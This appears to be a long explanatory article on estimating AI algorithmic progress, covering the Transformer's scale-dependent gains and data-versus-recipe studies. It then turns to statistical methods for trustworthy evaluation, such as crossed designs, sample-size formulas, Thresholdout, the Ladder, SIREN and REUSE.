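The second row shows the gain from a change in the rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and data. A 2020 rule put most of any increase into larger models, and a 2022 rule split it equally between the two. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from published formulas, assuming that developers had followed each rule in turn.

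The earlier estimate of 22,000× is about 6.5 times the total of 3,360×, but this understates the gap because the total covers 2012 to 2023, while the earlier estimate starts in 2014. At a halving time of 8 months, extending the earlier estimate back to 2012 would raise it to about 90,000×, almost 30 times the total.

The 352× is also very uncertain. The LSTM experiments stopped at about 10^17 operations, so the estimate assumes that the curves hold up to 100,000 times more operations. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, even with the predictions at 10^16 operations held fixed. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues published for ICML 2026 gave 6,930×, which a revision later halved. They also acknowledge that more thorough tuning could improve the LSTM, which would shrink the Transformer's lead.

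The 2024 study estimated the Transformer's gain at the same scale with its statistical model and found only 6.6×, with an interval from 3.2× to 28.2×. The model allowed for a fixed percentage reduction in loss from the Transformer, but not for an advantage that grows with scale. The two methods' estimates for the most important innovation of the period differ by a factor of about fifty, and no experiment at 10^22 operations has settled which is closer to the truth.

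### Progress without new inventions

If the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, the year term can show steady algorithmic progress even when no one is developing new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more computation than the last. Their efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when the baseline is an LSTM. When the baseline is an ordinary Transformer, the gain stays at 2×, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

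This also means that credit cannot be divided cleanly between computation and algorithms, because the extra computation and the Transformer each increased the gain from the other. Tillman illustrates this in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) with figures from the first version of the Gundlach study. The efficiency gain was 21,400× by 2025 if computation grew as it actually did, but only 155× if it stayed at 10^18 operations.

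Tillman thinks the study may even understate the role of scale. It treats the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a constant 2×, but two other studies found that the gain grows with computation. One estimated a 7× gain at 10^22 operations, and the other a 20× gain at 10^20.

Anson Ho accepts that scale matters but doubts it explains everything, partly because models improved considerably in the year before his 2026 article while training computation grew little. He suspects better data explains more of that improvement.

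### Algorithms or data?

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of training recipes and text collections, using one public recipe and one public collection from each year from 2019 to 2025. The training runs used up to 10^19 operations. At that maximum, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text gave an efficiency gain of 12.0×, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe gave 3.7×.

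These gains overlap, so the combined improvement was about 15× over the six years, or 1.57× a year, rather than the 44× they would make if multiplied together. The experiment measured performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Some of the newer text collections used filters designed to pick out text that improves performance, so part of the data gain may reflect a closer match to such questions. Patel and Han add that careful filtering may matter less for large models, and that many changes to the recipe helped mainly by making larger training runs possible.

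Participants in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, train a small model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on the same data and hardware. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses the competition's records to estimate an efficiency gain of about 1.6× a year since 2019, or 30× in total. Participants keep any change that helps the model reach that one target faster, so some of the gain may not carry over to other models.

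Including improvements in data would raise the 30× to about 300×, but Gundlach attributes much of the difference to how developers use data. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 model, on the same text many times, and more text of no better quality would have helped. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the total reduction since GPT-2 at 700×.

The highest estimates come from measuring how little training computation a developer needs to match an existing model. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least training computation. Distillation can make catching up seem to require less computation than it does, because the computation used to train the larger model usually isn't counted. However, Anson Ho notes that some studies found very fast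 progress even after trying to exclude distilled models.

| Study | What it compares | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | recipes and data at a small, fixed scale, 2019–2025 | 1.57× |
| Gundlach | speedrun records with fixed data, 2019–2026 | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | named innovations as computation grows, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | loss by calendar year, 2012–2023 | about 3× |
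| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro scores by period and developer, 2022–2025 | about 3.5× |
| MIRI | cheapest models to reach a given capability, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

The two lowest figures have the best experimental support, but they apply to small models and leave out gains that appear only at scale. They also leave out post-training, which has become much more important since 2024. With post-training included, Anson Ho's best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

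This uncertainty matters for forecasts of whether AI could keep accelerating its own development without more computing hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modeled that process and found that the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, more than all other inputs combined.

### Evidence from a solved problem

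Most of these estimates rely on test sets that developers can reuse, so much of the progress may be an illusion. Open problems in mathematics provide evidence that doesn't depend on a reusable test. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Sloan (2026) notes in *The human voice* that Alpöge had help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's developers and users certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

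The errors that inflate benchmark scores cannot explain this result. Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so the training data contained no proof to memorise. Choosing among many attempts does not invalidate the result either, because a proof that passes a reliable checker is correct no matter how many other attempts failed.

A single proof does not give a success rate, because it leaves out the problems the same system failed to solve. It also cannot show how much of the achievement came from better algorithms. Claude's developers could draw on more computation and data than those of earlier models, and Alpöge describes guiding the approach for much of the way, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Measuring the contribution of better algorithms would require a comparable attempt by a model trained with older algorithms,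 using the same computation, data and human help.

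## How can a researcher find out where a gain came from?

To measure the gain from a single new method, a researcher can train models with both the old and the new algorithm, apply the same selection rules to each, and compare the results on items that weren't used to make any choices. This experiment is affordable for one method, but nobody is likely to repeat a frontier training run with old algorithms just to measure what the new ones added.

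### Crossing algorithms with selection rules

The worked example of a 3.5-point gain left out one number, the score of the old algorithm's best checkpoint on fresh items. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether choosing a checkpoint helps both algorithms or only the new one. A crossed design fills in every combination:

1. Write down the algorithms, selection rules, training budget and seeds, and the comparison that will decide the claim.
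2. Train each algorithm once per seed and save the checkpoints.
3. Apply every selection rule to every run, using only the selection set, and record the chosen checkpoints.
4. Score all the recorded checkpoints once on the held-out items.
5. Compare the algorithms under each rule and the rules under each algorithm, averaging over seeds.

Chang and colleagues worked in this order when they trained their common-sense models, although they compared only selection rules. They recorded every choice of checkpoint before scoring any test item. All the rules apply to the same finished runs, so adding one requires more evaluation but no more training.

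The scores in this table are invented.

| | Final checkpoint | Chosen by validation accuracy | Gain from choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 50.0% | 51.5% | +1.5 |
| New algorithm | 51.0% | 51.2% | +0.2 |
| Gain from new algorithm | +1.0 | −0.3 | |

The new algorithm's gain depends on the rule for selecting a checkpoint. The gain is 1.0 point with the final checkpoint and −0.3 points with a checkpoint chosen by accuracy, so only someone who always keeps the final checkpoint should switch. Statisticians call this dependence an interaction, and its size here is −0.3 − 1.0 = −1.3 points. The average gain of 0.35 points applies to neither case. The new algorithm's runs may end more steadily, so that choosing a checkpoint by accuracy improves their results less.

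An interaction is harder to measure than a gain because it combines the errors of four scores instead of two. If those errors are independent and equally large, detecting an interaction takes twice as much data as detecting a gain of the same size. The ranking of Kang's robot policies reversed when the selection rule changed, but with three seeds the reversal could have been due to chance.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* rescored 24 combinations of model and training method under three selection rules. One of the paper's new methods led in mathematics on all three base models under every rule, but some methods separated by less than a point changed order depending on the rule. The larger leads therefore do not depend on the rule, and the smaller ones should not count as evidence for either method.

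The same grid can include other controls. An unchanged model can serve as a null control, and every algorithm should have the same budget for training and tuning. If familiarity with the task might explain the gain, the researcher can add train-before-test versions of each model.

### When there is too little data for separate sets

A researcher with few labelled examples can use each one for both choosing and testing a model update, in different rounds. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) divides the examples into three parts, chooses an update using two of them and tests it on the third, then rotates the parts. It accepts the update only if the lower end of an interval for the combined gain exceeds a fixed margin. It then chooses again using all the examples, so the test results are evidence about the selection procedure more than about the exact model it returns.

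Sunaryono compared BRIDGE with accepting any update that raised the validation score. In five collections of prediction tasks, 12.5% to 25.6% of the updates accepted that way brought no improvement on a separate test set. With BRIDGE, the share was at most 1.7%. Small gains were the least reliable. When the validation gain was half a point or less, 38% to 64% of the accepted updates brought no improvement on the test set, compared with 0% to 4% when the gain was above two points.

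### How many test items does a comparison need?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same items. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, which is the probability of detecting a gain that really exists, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · v / δ²

where n is the number of items, δ is the gain to detect, and v is the variance, from item to item, of the difference between the two models' scores. If v is 0.1 and the gain is 2 points, n is 7.85 × 0.1 / 0.02², or about 1,960 items.

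When answers are either right or wrong, v is almost equal to the share of items that only one of the models gets right, so a value of 0.1 means they disagree on about 10% of the items. Hu and Tang measured values from about 0.03 to 0.2 when a model rewrote its own prompt. Models with less in common can disagree more. Wang (2025) studied over 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that v is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one model. At 50% accuracy, that is 0.25.

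| Variance per item (v) | Items for a 1-point gain | Items for a 2-point gain | Items for a 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2,350 | 590 | 94 |
| 0.10 | 7,850 | 1,960 | 310 |
| 0.25 | 19,600 | 4,900 | 785 |

With the 500 problems of MATH-500, the smallest gain a researcher can reliably detect is about 4 points if the variance of the per-problem score differences between the two models is 0.1, and about 6 points if it is 0.25. Many published gains are smaller than that.

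Part of v comes from randomness in a model's answers, and the researcher can reduce that part by averaging several answers per question. In Miller's example with 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable gain from about 13 points to 7.5. Further answers help little, because the rest of the variance comes from differences between the questions. Wang finds that when two models answer the same questions, randomness usually contributes more variance than differences between the questions do, so averaging is often worthwhile.

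The formula assumes that questions are independent. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error on DROP was three times as large, as if the test had one ninth as many questions. The formula also assumes a single planned comparison. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

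### Test items and training seeds

Repeating a test on the same items does not show how much the result depends on those items. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52, with neither model's answers changing between runs. Every repetition shows the same 2-point lead, but another 100 questions could easily reverse it. When the claim is about algorithms, even a huge number of items cannot make up for too few training seeds.

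If a researcher trains R pairs of models and tests them all on the same n items, the standard error of the average gain is roughly

√(s²/R + v/n)

where s is the standard deviation of the true gain from one pair of training runs to the next. Only more training runs reduce the first term, while more items reduce the second.

Detecting a 2-point gain with 80% power requires a standard error of about 0.71 points. If v is 0.1, the noise from 1,960 items alone reaches that limit, so 1,960 items are enough to compare two finished models but too few to compare two algorithms, because training runs add their own variation. Suppose that s is 2 points, which is modest given that DPO's scores alone varied by 2.27 points between seeds in Li's experiments. With twice as many items, the researcher would still need about 16 pairs of training runs. Even with unlimited items, the researcher would need about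 eight.

The analysis also has to account for how the data were produced. Chang and colleagues drew 200 random orderings of the validation examples for each training run. They averaged the results within each run before calculating intervals, because treating the orderings as separate experiments would have made the intervals far too narrow. They also kept the seeds of each configuration together.

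### The reusable holdout

A held-out set loses its independence when its scores influence the next experiment. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could truly exceed 50% accuracy. They split the examples into a training half and a held-out half, then built a classifier from 500 features that appeared to predict the label in both. It scored over 63% on each half.

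Their remedy, Thresholdout, places a program between the researcher and the held-out data:

1. The researcher trains a model and submits it.
2. The program scores the model on the training data and on the held-out data.
3. If the two scores differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, for example 4 points, the researcher receives only the training score.
4. If they differ by more, the researcher receives the held-out score with random noise added, and the program deducts one from a fixed budget.
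5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The researcher learns little about particular held-out items this way, so they cannot easily fit a model to them. On the random data, Thresholdout prevented overfitting, although the accuracy it reported could still be off by up to the 4-point threshold. When 20 of the features carried information about the label, the procedure still found a good classifier.

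The guarantee holds only if the items are independent and come from a single source, and the researcher sees them only through the program. The number of items needed grows slowly with the number of questions asked, but it starts very high. Using the constants in the theorem, answering 100 questions to within 5 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one, requires about 5.5 million held-out items. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these constants for direct use, and their experiment used 10,000 items and looser settings. Thresholdout is also poorly suited to language models, because if the training data differ in kind from the test, the two scores will nearly always be far apart and the budget will soon run out.

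### The Ladder

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt designed a simpler procedure for public competitions. A submission receives a new score only if it beats the team's best so far by a set margin. Otherwise, the leaderboard repeats the old score. A version that needs no tuning sets the margin to one standard error of the difference between the two submissions.

Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder against an attack that requires no machine learning. A competitor submits random answers, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. By a rough calculation, 400 random submissions against 4,000 hidden labels would give the combined answer a public score of about 57%, although its true accuracy would still be 50%. The Ladder hides most of the small score differences that the attack exploits, and in Blum and Hardt's simulation its scores stayed close to the true accuracy.

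In the worst case, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of test items. The Ladder's error grows only with the cube root of log(kn)/n. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, the two procedures gave almost the same ranking, because the competitors had hardly overfitted. Blum and Hardt suggest that little overfitting is common because researchers who react only when a new model clearly beats the previous best already behave much as the Ladder would make them.

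The Ladder's main drawback is that it tracks only the best score. A team learns nothing about a small real improvement or about how much worse a failed idea was, so the procedure cannot supply the scores for a crossed design. It also assumes that each team has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

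### SIREN

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, start from the question a user of a prompt optimizer would ask. If someone runs the search with a certain budget and deploys the result, how well will it do on new items? The subject of the evaluation is then the whole tune-then-deploy procedure instead of one lucky winner. Their method, SIREN, begins when the search has ended:

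1. Freeze a shortlist of the candidates that the search produced.
2. Take a pool of items that the search did not use, and split it in half at random.
3. Score the shortlist on one half, and give candidates with higher scores more weight.
4. Calculate the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the other half.
5. Repeat this for ten random splits and average the results.
6. Randomly reweight the items' contributions 2,000 times to obtain an interval.

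Zhang and colleagues tested 11 models with two search methods on mathematics and law questions. The top score of the shortlist was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points.

However, the reference value favours SIREN because it uses SIREN's own weights. At the setting used in these tests, two candidates that score 60% and 50% receive weights of 52.5% and 47.5%, so SIREN's result is close to the average of the shortlist. But a user who deploys the best prompt wants to know how well that prompt will do. Another method in the study comes closer to measuring this. It repeatedly picks the top candidate on one half of the pool and scores it on the other half. Its results averaged only 0.7 to 0.9 points below the top score, so luck explains at most about that much of the excess, and the rest reflects the winner's real advantage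 over the other candidates.

Zhang and colleagues use gradual weights because picking a single winner makes the intervals unreliable when candidates are nearly tied. In their simulations, 95% intervals contained the true value only 89.8% of the time in that case, compared with at least 93.7% with gradual weights.

SIREN needs a separate pool of items. Its interval treats the search as finished and the shortlist as fixed, so it does not show how much the result would change if someone ran the search again. A claim about the search method still requires several complete runs.

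### REUSE

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, address loops that keep modifying a system and testing it on the same items. Their method, REUSE, aims to ensure that every modification the loop accepts, or "promotes", is a real improvement:

1. Before the search starts, set aside evaluation items that nobody has used in development.
2. In each round, compare every candidate with the current system, counting the items that only one of them gets right.
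3. Calculate how likely the candidate's share of these items would be if it were no better than the current system.
4. Promote a candidate only if this probability is below the limit for that round. If several pass, promote the one with the largest gain.
5. Tell the search which candidate won, if any, but reveal no scores.

The last step makes it possible to correct for reuse. If the search learns only the decisions, then the evaluation items can affect later candidates only through the sequence of decisions. After t − 1 rounds with K candidates each and p promotions, there are C(t − 1, p)·K^p possible sequences. REUSE divides the permitted risk among all of them, so each comparison has an error allowance of

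α·w·u / (C(t − 1, p)·K^(p+1))

where α is the permitted chance of any false promotion in the whole run, and w and u are fractions that share it out over rounds and promotions.

With α at 5% and eight candidates per round, the allowance falls from 0.16% in the first round to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ by round 100, after three promotions. If a candidate and the current system disagree on 10% of 2,000 items, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect rises from about 2.7 points to 6.0 over those rounds. With 10,000 items, it rises from about 1.2 points to 2.7. A long search therefore needs either many items or large improvements.

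In the live tests, a language model repeatedly modified a program that classifies types of forest, for 200 rounds with 30 different seeds. Sun and colleagues used 50,000 separate examples to judge whether each promotion was real. These are the results with 2,000 evaluation items:

| Rule | Promotions per run | False promotions, all runs | Final real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate with any positive gain | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
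| Population-based search | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 |
| McNemar's test at the 5% level | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Error allowance split equally over all tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

The population-based search had the highest share of false promotions, at 20.7%. REUSE had none, but its final system was no better than the one from the simplest rule. False promotions did little harm here, because the real improvements outweighed them. Hu and Tang also found that stricter acceptance rules did not produce better prompts. REUSE is useful because a developer can trust each recorded step, which matters most when a bad change would be expensive or dangerous.

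REUSE's lead over the equal split is harder to explain. With eight candidates per round, its limit is already stricter than the equal split's after a single promotion, yet REUSE promoted more than twice as many modifications. The difference is probably due partly to how candidates reached the test. The experiment covers only one classification task, so it doesn't show how REUSE performs with coding agents or language model training.

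### What a small fresh test can show

A developer who only wants to know the total gain can score the first and last versions of a system on fresh items. Hu and Tang tried this with 64 fresh items on loops that had used 16 items for selection. The check took 128 evaluations per loop, a tenth of what the loop had used. It removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7.

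An error of 5.7 points is still as large as many of the gains a developer hopes to find. It is close to the standard error of 5.6 points that the variance formula gives for v = 0.2 and 64 items. Reducing that to 2 points would take 500 items. The fresh items can also be used for only one decision, because reusing them after a change would turn them into a selection set.

These methods cannot fix a benchmark that measures the wrong construct. Suppose a new training algorithm helps a model remember the function names that SWE-bench Verified's tests require but its problem descriptions omit. A crossed design would correctly attribute the gain to the algorithm, and the gain would reappear with new seeds. Adding items with the same fault would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be an estimate of the wrong quantity.
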